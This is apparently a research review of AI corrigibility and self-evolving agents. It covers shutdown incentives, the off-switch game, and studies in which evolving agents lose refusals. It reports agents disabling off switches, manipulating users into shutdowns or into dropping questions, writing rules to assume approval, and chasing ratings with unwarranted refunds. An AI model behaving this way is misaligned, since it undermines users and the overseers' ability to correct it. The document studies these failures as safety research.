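Suppose the file assistant's expected score is 100 points for the rest of its work or 10 for a clean shutdown. The compensation $\theta$ is then $100 - 10 = 90$ points, so the expected score is 100 whether or not anyone presses the button.

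The LessWrong entry *Utility indifference* reports that an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein exposed a flaw in this version, and attributes it to the minus sign in front of $U_Y$. For example, suppose the file assistant could run slightly faster by deleting the code that shuts it down cleanly. The best shutdown it could then achieve would be worth 0 points instead of 10, but because of the minus sign, $\theta$ would rise from 90 to 100 and make up the difference. The assistant would lose nothing by breaking its own off switch, so the small gain in speed would be enough reason to do it.

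The builder could fix $\theta$ permanently at 90. An assistant that broke the switch would then lose 10 points whenever someone pressed the button. But once the assistant has done half its day's work and expects only 50 more points, a shutdown is still worth $10 + 90 = 100$, so it has an incentive to get somebody to press the button.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) proposes using this incentive as a safety feature by giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If the AI escaped people's control, it would switch itself off instead of doing harm. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, for example by threatening damage. Goldstein considers this objection less serious than it sounds, partly because an AI with access to its own off button would press it. Self-evolving agents pose another difficulty, because a loop that scores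 versions on completed tasks would discard any version that switched itself off early.

Even when indifference works, it only removes a reason to resist. It gives the agent no reason to keep the shutdown button working, and Nayebi notes that indifference methods don't ensure that the agent is honest or that its successors inherit the behaviour. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal had been shown to meet all their criteria.

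### An agent that is unsure what people want

In the shutdown problem, the agent knows its utility function and people are an obstacle to maximising it. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what that utility is. The robot has to learn it from what the person does.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to the question of when a robot would leave its off switch alone. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person, $U_a$, it doesn't know. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same set-up as a game in which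 Nature first draws the value of the action, and the robot knows only the probabilities of the possible values.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times (-10) = 2$$

An informed person would allow the action when it is good and switch the robot off when it is bad, so waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$$

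The robot gains 4 by leaving the decision to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person decides rationally, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. Waiting helps only if the person's choice carries information about whether the action is good. If lightning triggered the switch, for example, it would be as likely to go off for a good action as for a bad one, and the robot would have no reason to wait.

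People make mistakes, however. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is good, and let the person make the wrong decision with probability $e$. Waiting is then worth $10(p - e)$ and acting at once is worth $10(2p - 1)$. As long as $p$ is at least 0.5, so that acting beats switching off, the gain from waiting is

$$10\,(1 - p - e)$$

The robot should wait only if its own chance of being wrong, $1 - p$, is greater than the person's.

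| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Gain if the person never errs | Gain if the person errs 5% of the time | Gain if the person errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 99% | 0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −2 |

A robot that is 99% sure its action is right will bypass anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. Sometimes people want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot with the wrong objective can be just as confident as one with the right objective. The table may be too pessimistic about important decisions, because it uses the same error rate for every decision, while in the paper's model people err mostly when little is at stake.

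A builder could try to keep the robot permanently unsure, but the paper shows that a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value for its user. The loss is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from. The model also assumes that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the person's wishes. If there are other sources, the robot may have a reason to disable the switch, gather the information elsewhere, and then decide for itself whether to act. Nayebi also notes that in a version of the game by Garber and colleagues, where the person and the assistant see different things, giving the person more information can make the assistant less willing to wait.

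This kind of deference survives self-modification for a while. If the robot in the example rewrote itself to be certain that the action was good, it would act at once. By its present beliefs, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 6, so it has a reason to stay uncertain. Goal preservation helps people here because the goal the robot preserves is to serve the person.

The protection disappears as the agent learns, and the agent may learn the wrong thing. Suppose the file assistant assumes that users click "OK" on 90% of good deletions and 10% of bad ones. It starts out 60% sure that a certain kind of deletion is good, and the user clicks "OK" once. By Bayes' rule, the assistant is now 93% sure. Its 7% chance of being wrong is lower than the user's assumed error rate of 10%, so it stops asking about deletions of that kind. But if the user clicked "OK" out of habit, the click carried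 no information, and the assistant had no good reason to stop asking. A better planner would make the same mistake, because the error is in the assumption about what clicks mean.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi doesn't rely on uncertainty. An agent that maximises a single reward, Nayebi argues, can't meet all of Soares and colleagues' criteria in every environment with three features. The agent can shut itself down for a reward of zero; it can tamper with its reward and collect more than it could honestly earn; and some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still earn a positive reward. Nayebi therefore splits the agent's utility into five separate terms, in order of priority:

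1. Deference: the agent waits for approval before it acts.
2. Switch access: it leaves the chance that the off switch works unchanged.
3. Truthfulness: every statement it makes is true.
4. Low impact: it preserves people's ability to pursue a range of other goals afterwards.
5. Task reward, which has an upper and a lower limit.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these terms, as it would with an ordinary penalty, but the task reward is limited and the weights are large enough that no task success can outweigh a violation. For example, suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1 and every irreversible step gets the full impact penalty. The weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the total by 14 points, because the deference term falls from +7 to −7. Truthfulness, low impact and the task together can raise it by at most $8 + 3 + 2 = 13$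 points, so the agent always waits for approval.

Nayebi proves that, for a single decision, the best policy under such weights meets all the criteria except the one about successors, which doesn't apply. The result also tolerates some error. With the weights above, if the planning error plus four times the error in the agent's learned utility is 0.01, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or takes an irreversible step is at most about 2.3%.

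The result for many decisions is much weaker than it first appears. It requires each safety margin to be larger than

$$2 B_{\max} \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the weights, with the task weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The margin against irreversible steps is smaller than the fourth weight, and $B_{\max}$ is more than four times the fourth weight, because the three weights above it are larger still. The requirement can therefore hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Such an agent gives a reward two steps away about 1% of the weight of an immediate one. Even then, the bound on the probability of failure grows more than ninefold with each added step, so it soon exceeds 100% and says nothing about a long lineage. Tětek and colleagues' $\epsilon$-optimiser had the same trouble, since in both cases discounting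 hides the harm that later steps do.

The terms leave gaps. The truthfulness term checks whether each statement is true, not whether the agent has said enough. The assistant could say "I found a duplicate of this photo. Delete it?" without mentioning that the duplicate is the user's only backup. An agent that says nothing also gets a full truthfulness score. Because the agent waits for approval before every action, a user with 10,000 files to tidy would have to approve many requests and would probably stop reading them.

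Corrigibility doesn't guarantee a good result either. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the criteria for corrigibility and still do net harm, or violate them and still benefit people. To show that the corrigible agent is also beneficial, Nayebi has to assume a vigilant overseer who switches the agent off whenever continuing has a lower expected value than stopping. This overseer resembles the informed human in the off-switch game, so the result doesn't settle what happens when the agent understands the situation much better than the overseer does.

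Nayebi would hard-wire the five ranked terms and have every new agent inherit them word for word, so the design assumes inheritance rather than deriving it. An ideal realistic agent would keep the terms anyway, as it would any penalty in its utility function. It would also have to ask before rewriting itself, because that is an action too. But if an attacker or a faulty update overwrites the terms, no general test can determine whether the resulting agent is safe. Nayebi's proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop running, which no program can answer in every case. For any program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if the program stops and otherwise stays idle. A test that could recognise every unsafe agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

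People may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, and they can check an agent for a limited time. Nayebi shows that a randomised procedure can efficiently decide whether an agent violates corrigibility within a fixed number of steps. A self-evolving agent would need a new check whenever it ran past that number.

### When people's preferences change

The three proposals so far treat what people want as fixed, whether or not the agent knows what that is. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decades of research in psychology and economics to argue that people's preferences aren't fixed. People have several layers of preferences at once, from passing urges and practical goals to long-term commitments and abstract values, and these can conflict. Preferences also change with age, hunger and approaching deadlines. After a difficult choice, people often value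 the option they picked more than they did before.

The wording of a question can also change what people say they want. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people liked a medical treatment more when the description gave the share of patients who survived than when it gave the share who died, although the numbers were equivalent. The wording of a confirmation question therefore affects which preference a self-evolving agent records for the user, and an agent that can edit the question can influence that record.

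Kanwal and Tran's main concern is that AI systems help to form the preferences they serve. An agent that people score on satisfaction can improve its score by giving them what they want, or by getting them to want what it already does. Suppose a user gives the file assistant a rating of 0.8 a month when it asks sensible questions before deleting files. The assistant could instead spend one month asking about every temporary file. Its rating falls to 0.3, but the user grows so tired of questions that from then on an assistant that never asks gets 0.95. Over a year, the sensible policy earns

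$$12 \times 0.8 = 9.6$$

and wearing the user down earns

$$0.3 + 11 \times 0.95 = 10.75$$

An objective that adds up the ratings as they come in therefore favours wearing the user down. A loop that compared versions over a full year would select for this even if the assistant didn't intend it, but a loop that compared them over a month would not. The mistake resembles that of the hedonistic agent, which scores each future by the utility function it will have by then, except that here the user's preferences change.

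Scoring the whole year by the user's January preferences reduces the reward for wearing the user down, but it also ignores real changes of mind. If an assistant that never asks is worth 0.2 a month by those preferences, wearing the user down scores only 2.5. But if the user buys a good backup service in March and sincerely stops wanting questions, an assistant that serves the January preferences will keep asking all year. It might even discourage the purchase, since by those preferences a user who no longer wants questions has changed for the worse.

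No choice of date solves this, because what matters is why the preferences changed. Kanwal and Tran propose that AI systems should keep people's preferences developing in ways that are coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, free from manipulation beyond set bounds, and acceptable to the people themselves on reflection. These requirements are sensible, but a builder would still have to turn them into something a loop can measure. Asking users to reflect may not be enough, since a user who has been worn down may well say, on reflection, that the questions were a nuisance.

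### Selecting agents by changing norms

*Agent Alignment in Evolving Social Norms* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that included people's changing preferences in the score used to select agents. It argues that training a model on fixed human values isn't enough for agents that evolve, because the model's alignment may fade as the agent adapts. Its method, EvolutionaryAgent, keeps agents that conform to current social norms and replaces those that don't.

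The agents live in a simulated society that runs from 2000 to 2050, with one generation per decade. Each has a persona, a career, and views about the world, life and values. These evolve along with the agent's memory, while the language model's weights stay fixed. An observer, which can be a person or a language model, reads a record of each agent's actions and its answers to a questionnaire about the current norms, then gives the agent a fitness score and written feedback.

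The agents with the highest scores survive and are more likely to reproduce. An offspring inherits each trait from one parent or the other with equal probability, and a language model may then rewrite some of its traits. The offspring replace the agents with the lowest scores. Finally, the norms themselves change:

$$r_{g+1} = \text{Evolve}(h_\lambda, r_v), \quad \lambda \in \text{top } q\% \text{ of agents}$$

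where $r_{g+1}$ is the next generation's norms, $h_\lambda$ is the behaviour of the fittest agents and $r_v$ is a general direction that the researchers set at the start. In the paper's illustration, one generation's norms stress a fair distribution of the benefits of technology and another's stress environmental sustainability.

Averaged over three runs, the agents came to fit the changing norms better while keeping their ability at general tasks. This shows that selection can track changing norms, at least among the simulated characters that language models of that time could play. The result is less informative about whether agents should follow those norms, because the score rewards conformity. If the norms became cruel, the loop would select for cruelty just as efficiently.

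The experiment also has the feedback that worries Kanwal and Tran. The next norms are made from the behaviour of the best-scoring agents, so the population partly sets the standard it is judged by. If the observer favours agents that talk at length about sustainability, those agents' other habits also enter the next norms, whether or not anyone wanted them. Li and colleagues limit this by fixing the direction of change, but that direction is a short text that a language model has to interpret. The original question also remains, since people may come to want a different direction.

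### May an agent revise its own principles?

Companies now write long documents of principles for their models and keep the right to change those documents. *The Enlightened Absolutists* objects that what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution is not really a constitution, because the company writes, interprets and enforces it, and can rewrite it at any time. This does let people correct mistakes in the text, but the corrections only help if the model continues to accept them. *Constitutional AI Alignment* raises the concern that a very capable model might look for a logic behind its principles and, if it found only a list, ask how much of the list was negotiable.

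An agent that edits its principles needs a standard for judging the edits. If it judges them by the new text, it can approve any edit, even one that permits every action. Judging them by the old text is safer, but the old text can be interpreted in different ways. "Ask before deleting a file" might become "Ask before deleting an important file", which seems reasonable because nobody cares about temporary files. The next version could be "Ask before deleting a file the user would miss". A reader might accept each edit as a clarification of the previous version, but by the end the agent decides when it needs to ask the user. A utility function written as a formula wouldn't drift in this way, but any mistakes in it would remain.

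Early evidence suggests that present models would not use such freedom to loosen their principles. *What Happens When AI Aligns Itself?* (Naam, 2026) let AI models edit the documents that define their guiding principles. Every model added rules to make itself more honest, to protect people more diligently from harm, and to put the wellbeing of users and society above that of the company that made it. This is encouraging but weak evidence about evolution over many generations. Models learn from a great deal of text in which honesty and care for others are the expected answers, so a model asked to improve a statement of principles may write what such statements usually contain without acting on it later. Many people would also approve of a model that puts society's wellbeing above its maker's, but the maker is usually the one in a position to correct the model.

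In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam says that developers should use each other's AIs to check their own. At least then a model would not judge the edits it proposed. This check would help less if the models shared blind spots, which is likely when they learn from much of the same text.

Models can already improve alignment when someone else supplies the standard. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods to reduce ten known failures in other models, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods reduced the failures significantly, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't trained on and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each, did worse. Success was measured on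 public benchmarks that the agents hadn't chosen. Chen and colleagues consider the work comparatively safe to automate for this reason, and contrast it with tasks where flawed human judgement could let an agent's errors pass. Deciding what a model's principles should be is one of those tasks, because people disagree about the answer and no benchmark can settle it.

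## What happens to safety when agents evolve for task success alone?

Most self-evolution loops select for task success alone. Since 2025, several groups have run such loops and measured safety before and after. The agents usually became less safe, even when every task they evolved on was harmless. The declines ranged from under 2 percentage points to 45. The agents mostly became less cautious, and there is little sign so far that they developed new goals.

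### Four parts of the agent

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined the term "misevolution" in *Your Agent May Misevolve* and looked for it in four parts of an agent: the model's weights, memory, tools, and workflow (the sequence of steps in which one or more models handle a task). For three of these, they tested the same agent before and after evolution on RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests for malicious code that an agent should refuse.

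| What evolved | Agent | Evolved on | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, 7-billion-parameter coding model | Coding problems it set itself | 31.3% | 0.6% |
| Memory | SE-Agent with Qwen3-Coder-480B | Three rounds of software repair | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow with Qwen2.5-72B | 20 rounds of coding tasks | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute-Zero, one model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and trains on the results. Shao and colleagues tested four models trained this way on three general sets of harmful requests. All four became less safe on all three sets, by 2.7 to 11.6 percentage points, even though the coding problems contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training for 200 steps and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. SEAgent operates a computer and sets itself harder tasks based on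 its failures. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before evolving and 55.3% afterwards, although it became safer on the cases involving CAPTCHAs.

SE-Agent learned only by writing down strategies from its repair work and reading them before later tasks, and its weights never changed. Its refusal rate on requests for malicious code fell by 45 percentage points, but it produced working malicious code for only 20.6% of them. It neither refused nor succeeded on about a quarter of the requests.

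Memory can also make an agent unsafe suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran a customer-service agent through 100 simulated rounds, and it stayed safe until about round 60. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring high ratings. Each safety check used only ten test questions. In a larger test, the researchers gave seven models 40 sets of handwritten memories, and the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases on average. Without the memories, no model did anything unsafe. With them, one medical agent told a patient who had been shot to take deep breaths. The test does not measure how often models would acquire such misleading memories on their own.

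The workflow result has a simple possible explanation. AFlow's search settled on asking the model for three answers and letting a final step choose among them, and that step tended to pick the more detailed answer. Suppose each answer has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal and the final step returns a refusal only when all three are. If the answers were independent, the refusal rate would be

$$0.363^3 \approx 4.8\%$$

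which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. Three answers to one request are rarely independent, so the match may be partly luck. But a refusal rate can clearly collapse while the model stays exactly as willing to refuse as before.

The tool experiment is the weakest of the four as evidence about evolution. Eight models each worked through 25 pairs of tasks, making a tool in the first task that they could reuse in the second, and 65.5% of the runs were unsafe. No comparison agent did the second task without a stored tool, so it is unclear how much of the unsafe behavior came from reuse. One of the separate examples shows how reuse can go wrong. An agent made a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then applied it to medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

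### When breaking the rule pays

The customer-service agent earned its high rating by giving in to an unreasonable request. In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of incentive with experiments in which an agent can earn more by abandoning behaviour it was trained to show. They use "tipping" for the point at which an agent switches to breaking the rule and keeps breaking it. The weights again stay fixed, and the agent learns from a record of its past choices and rewards.

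The first rule was to use a coding tool on hard mathematics problems. Using the tool subtracted 0.7 units from an agent's payoff, and unaided reasoning subtracted 0.2. A correct answer to an easy problem earned 1.2, so an agent that could solve it either way netted 0.5 with the tool and 1.0 without. A correct answer to a hard problem earned 5.0, so the tool was worth using if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. Han and colleagues gave the agents easy problems and then tested them on 157 hard ones.

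| Model | Tool use at the start | After five rounds | Accuracy at the start | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6% | 47.1% | 32.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2% | 24.8% | 54.8% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B trained on preference pairs | 59.2% | 28.7% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B trained by reinforcement learning | 57.3% | 17.2% | 59.2% | 45.2% |

Both trained versions started out more accurate than the plain Qwen model and finished slightly less accurate. Their tool use fell gradually over several rounds, but this can't explain all of the lost accuracy. After one easy problem, the accuracy of the model trained on preference pairs had already dropped from 62.4% to 52.9%, while its tool use had only gone from 59.2% to 58.6%. The longer prompt may have distracted the model, and Han and colleagues did not control for that.

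A game for eight agents showed something closer to tipping. In each of three rounds, every agent chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20%; otherwise it shrank by 20%. Training against collusion worked at first. When success required four colluders, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% and 35.7% under the two training methods. But when two or four colluders were enough, early successes encouraged other agents to collude, and the effect of the training weakened. When the game required six or eight, early failures reinforced the training, and collusion often fell almost to zero.

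In one published version of the game, "colluding" means investing in a shared public pool, which hurts nobody, and each agent is prompted to maximise its capital. The result therefore shows that incentives override a trained habit, but it is weaker evidence that agents will abandon a rule that protects people.

A third experiment had a contrasting result. Eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number, such as a city's noise limit. Some were assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. Untrained Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1-mini increasingly made proposals against their assigned side. The version that Han and colleagues had trained to keep to its role rarely broke it in any round.

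### Learning from harmless tasks

Agents can apparently become less safe even without an attacker or rewards for rule-breaking. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models gather experience from harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household, then gave them harmful tasks. In one design the agents drew on a fixed store of past workflows, and in the other they kept adding lessons as they worked. The models' weights stayed fixed in both.

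With the fixed store, the share of harmful tasks that agents carried out rose in all 21 combinations of model and test, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. On a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17% to 23% and GPT-4o's from 37% to 50%.

Any long addition to the prompt might have had this effect. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount. The table shows the share of harmful browser tasks carried out, this time by the agents that kept adding lessons.

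| Model | No experience | With experience | Equally long instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Length alone had almost no effect on safety, so the content of the lessons made the agents less safe. Retrieving more lessons at a time also reduced safety, although each lesson was harmless by itself.

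Annotators then read the cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons involved were about completing tasks. In one case, the user asked a household agent to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The agent retrieved a note to find and activate key components such as lighting, and it planned to do as asked. The note had come from harmless tasks, where switching things on was appropriate.

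Some of the apparent safety loss was a gain in competence. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the experience mainly fixed the format of the agent's output. The agent had earlier failed to carry out the harmful task because its plan was unusable, rather than because it had refused. On the browser tasks, this explained at most 17% of cases.

In the longest run, which used Qwen3-32B and lasted more than 800 steps, the share of harmful tasks the agent carried out rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly twenty more of the 657 test cases. In the shorter runs, the share rose mostly early on and then levelled off. Safety didn't recover in these runs, but it didn't collapse either.

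Real users also make harmful requests, so Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agent's experience. Memories of carrying them out made GPT-4o progressively less safe. Memories of refusing them limited this decline, even alongside memories of compliance, but the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks. A score based on task success would therefore penalize this protection. Such a score can also miss harm. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Practice Makes Unsafe* that when attackers wrote some of the tasks, evolution improved harmless work in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and method and increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

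### Tracing failures to the agent's own updates

Comparing an agent's responses to standard harmful requests before and after it evolves doesn't show which lesson caused a failure, and few users make requests like asking for malware. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested ordinary requests to a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, and bank and health records. The assistant could rewrite one of three parts of its harness: its controller files (the standing instructions), its memory procedures, or its tools and skills.

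The benchmark has 48 sequences, one for each combination of three writable parts, four areas of life and four kinds of harm. In each sequence, the assistant does five tasks, receives feedback and may update itself. Das and colleagues then freeze it and give it five more tasks as safety tests. A paired assistant that has never evolved takes the same tests. Across three models, each kind of assistant takes 720 tests.

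The evolved assistants failed 316 of the 720 safety tests (43.9%), while their non-evolving partners failed none. The evolved assistants also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for their partners. Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna improved on these tasks regardless of which part they could rewrite. Kimi K2.5 improved when it rewrote its controller files or memory, but its completion rate fell by 12.5 percentage points when it rewrote its tools.

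| Model | Safety failures after evolution | Failures of the non-evolving partner |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% (146 of 240) | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.8% (98 of 240) | 0 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 30.0% (72 of 240) | 0 |

The zeros follow from how Das and colleagues chose the tests, so these figures are not base rates. They began with tests that the non-evolving assistant passed, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that the evolved assistant failed and the non-evolving one passed. Such a search can find a difference even between identical agents. If two agents each fail a quarter of the time at random, the first fails and the second passes on about 19% of tests, and the chance of this happening at least once in five tries is about 65%. A language-model judge reduces this risk by checking whether each failure can be traced to an earlier update.

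A fairer comparison uses every version of the tasks that the search tried. Over 3,435 attempts each, the evolved assistants failed 32.2% of the time and their partners 24.3%. Only the evolved assistant failed on 514 of these versions, and only its partner failed on 242. Evolution seems to have done real harm, but far less than one would infer from a contrast of 316 to 0. Even the lower figures come from tasks that a program wrote while looking for failures, so they don't predict how often an assistant would fail in daily use.

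The updates are more informative than the failure rates. After some office tasks, Kimi K2.5 wrote a rule to assume the usual limits on delegated authority whenever approval was needed. It later drafted a message telling a supplier's coordinator that internal approvals were complete. GPT 5.6 Luna built a tool for coordinating hiking trips that hid booking references only if the caller asked it to. Tools and skills produced failures most often, in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for controller files and 37.1% for memory.

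Some cases are less clear. Grok 4.3 wrote a rule to include full insurance numbers in all administrative work, and later, at the user's request, put bank details into a note to a friend about dinner. Whether this is a failure depends on how far an assistant should protect people from their own instructions. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, including its own, but it agreed well with people on a sample of 70 safety judgements, with two false alarms and no missed failures.

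The pairing attributes a failure to evolution as a whole. Das and colleagues point out that attributing it to a particular rule would require a second assistant that differs only in that rule. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports that losses of ability in self-evolving agents concentrate in a few lineages, so average performance can improve while some agents get much worse. Safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%.

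### Which explanations the data test

The best-supported explanation is that agents apply useful habits in situations where those habits don't fit. Zhao and colleagues tested this explanation directly by replacing the lessons with other text of the same length, and Shao and colleagues' models did nothing unsafe without the misleading memories. This may happen partly because agents trust their memories too much. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering a little over a quarter of the loss.

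A second explanation is that refusing lowers an agent's score, so selection removes it. This is plausible, but most of these experiments couldn't test it because the agents evolved on harmless tasks, with nothing to refuse. Han and colleagues did penalize following a rule, though their rules had little to do with harm. Zhao and colleagues found that remembered refusals reduce success on harmless tasks, which suggests that a loop scoring only success would discard such memories. A direct test would include harmful requests among the tasks and compare a loop that counts refusing them as a failure with one that counts it as a success.

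The third explanation applies only when the weights change. Developers usually add safety training late, and later updates may easily disturb it. Shao and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and their results are consistent with it. So is the unrestrained baseline in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), where refusals settled at around 70–75% after 500 steps in three model families. But at least two of the four Absolute-Zero models also became less safe, even though they started as base models without the usual safety training. It's also unclear whether the problem is specific to self-evolution. Das and colleagues cite earlier research in which ordinary further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety. Researchers would have to compare self-training with the same amount of ordinary training to find out. A short round of safety training after evolution raised one Absolute-Zero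 model's safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original 64%.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* interprets its consistent results as a sign of a fundamental tension between ability and safety. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of the field, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue more cautiously that success on one task is evidence that an update is useful there, but not permission for the agent to use it everywhere. Selection that ignores this distinction can cause drift even when usefulness and safety don't conflict. The evidence fits their reading better. GPT 5.6 Luna's hiking tool would have been just as useful if Luna had built it to hide booking references by default.

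### Lost refusals and changed goals

Most of these tests give the agent a harmful request, so they can detect only whether it has stopped refusing such requests. They can't detect a change in its goals that would lead it to pursue something people don't want without being asked.

In cases where the weights stayed fixed, the model's learned goals can't have changed in any lasting way. Removing the memory or restoring the old workflow should bring back the earlier behaviour. The refund agent comes closest to having a new goal, because it began offering unrequested refunds to get good ratings. But that aim was stored in its memory, where a person could find and delete it.

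The SEABench assistants changed their written instructions, which people also call an objective. A rule to assume approval changes what the assistant is told to do, and the assistant wrote that rule itself after requests for faster or more complete work. Neither the user nor an attacker had asked it to become less careful.

It is harder to tell whether an agent's goals have changed when its weights have been retrained. After its self-training, SEAgent clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. It may have come to disregard the risk, or it may have become worse at recognising it. None of these studies tested for changed goals, which would require clearing the agent's memory, restoring its original harness, and checking whether the retrained model consistently pursued some unwanted outcome in unrelated situations where nobody had suggested it.

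The difference affects how a builder repairs and tests an agent. A builder can delete a bad memory and keep the rest of what the agent has learned, but going back to earlier weights discards everything learned since. The most common safety test in these experiments, a set of harmful requests, would have missed the change in the file assistant, which could still refuse every request for malware after it had stopped asking users before deleting their files.

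## Do preference constraints inside the evolution loop work?

Since 2025, several groups have built preference constraints into training and evolution loops and found that they mostly hold. Models kept refusing harmful requests through thousands of steps of self-training, and customer-service agents followed company policy without any violations, usually with little loss in task performance. But a program or a classifier could check nearly all of these preferences, and few of them conflicted with the task.

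The changes a method can catch depend on what it constrains. It may constrain features inside the model, the direction training moves the weights, edits to the harness, the agent's outputs, or how far the agent's answers drift from its first ones.

### Holding a safety circuit still

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, published in August 2026, showed that self-training weakened refusals in three model families. It also proposes a remedy, Circuit-Anchored Evolution, which assumes that a small group of features inside the model produces its refusals. The method penalizes changes to those features during training but not changes to the rest of the model.

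Each layer of a language model passes on a list of numbers called activations. Single activations are hard to interpret, so researchers train a separate network, a transcoder, to rewrite them as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. To find the features behind refusals, the method runs 1,429 prompts from three collections through the original model and scores each feature $k$ by

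$$\alpha_k = f_k \cdot \frac{\partial \ln \pi(\text{refusal} \,|\, x)}{\partial f_k}$$

where $f_k$ is the feature's activation on prompt $x$. The fraction is the rate at which the log-probability of a refusal rises with the feature, so the score estimates how much the feature contributes to refusing. Features that score highly in all three collections form the safety circuit, which contains 1.2% to 1.8% of all features, depending on the model.

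Training then increases

$$L_{\text{evol}} - \lambda L_{\text{anchor}}, \qquad L_{\text{anchor}} = \mathbb{E}_x \Big[ \sum_{k \in S} D_{KL}\big(f_k(x;\theta_0) \,\|\, f_k(x;\theta)\big) \Big]$$

where $L_{\text{evol}}$ is the evolution objective, $S$ the safety circuit, $\theta_0$ the original weights and $\theta$ the present ones. KL divergence compares probability distributions, but an activation is a single number. One of the paper's solutions is to treat each activation as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$. The divergence then becomes $(f_k - f_k^0)^2 / 2\sigma^2$, with $f_k^0$ the original activation, so the penalty grows with the square of the change.

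Before evolution begins, the program stores the circuit's activations on a set of reference prompts. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Calculate the change in weights that would raise the evolution objective.
2. Run 64 reference prompts through the present model and record the circuit's activations.
3. Compare them with the stored ones and calculate the change in weights that would reduce the difference.
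4. Apply both changes together, giving the second a weight of $\lambda$.

The penalty is always measured against the original model, so it also reflects small changes that add up over many steps. But a large enough gain on the evolution objective can outweigh the penalty.

The paper tested the method mainly on three small models, which trained themselves for 500 steps. The table shows the share of 520 harmful prompts that each model refused. These prompts were not used to find the circuit.

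| Model | Before | After, no constraint | After, with the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 99.04% | 69.85% | above 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 98.65% | 75.38% | above 95% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 96.22% | 72.13% | above 95% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 98.65% | 61.24% | 95.81% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 69.85% | 98.47% |

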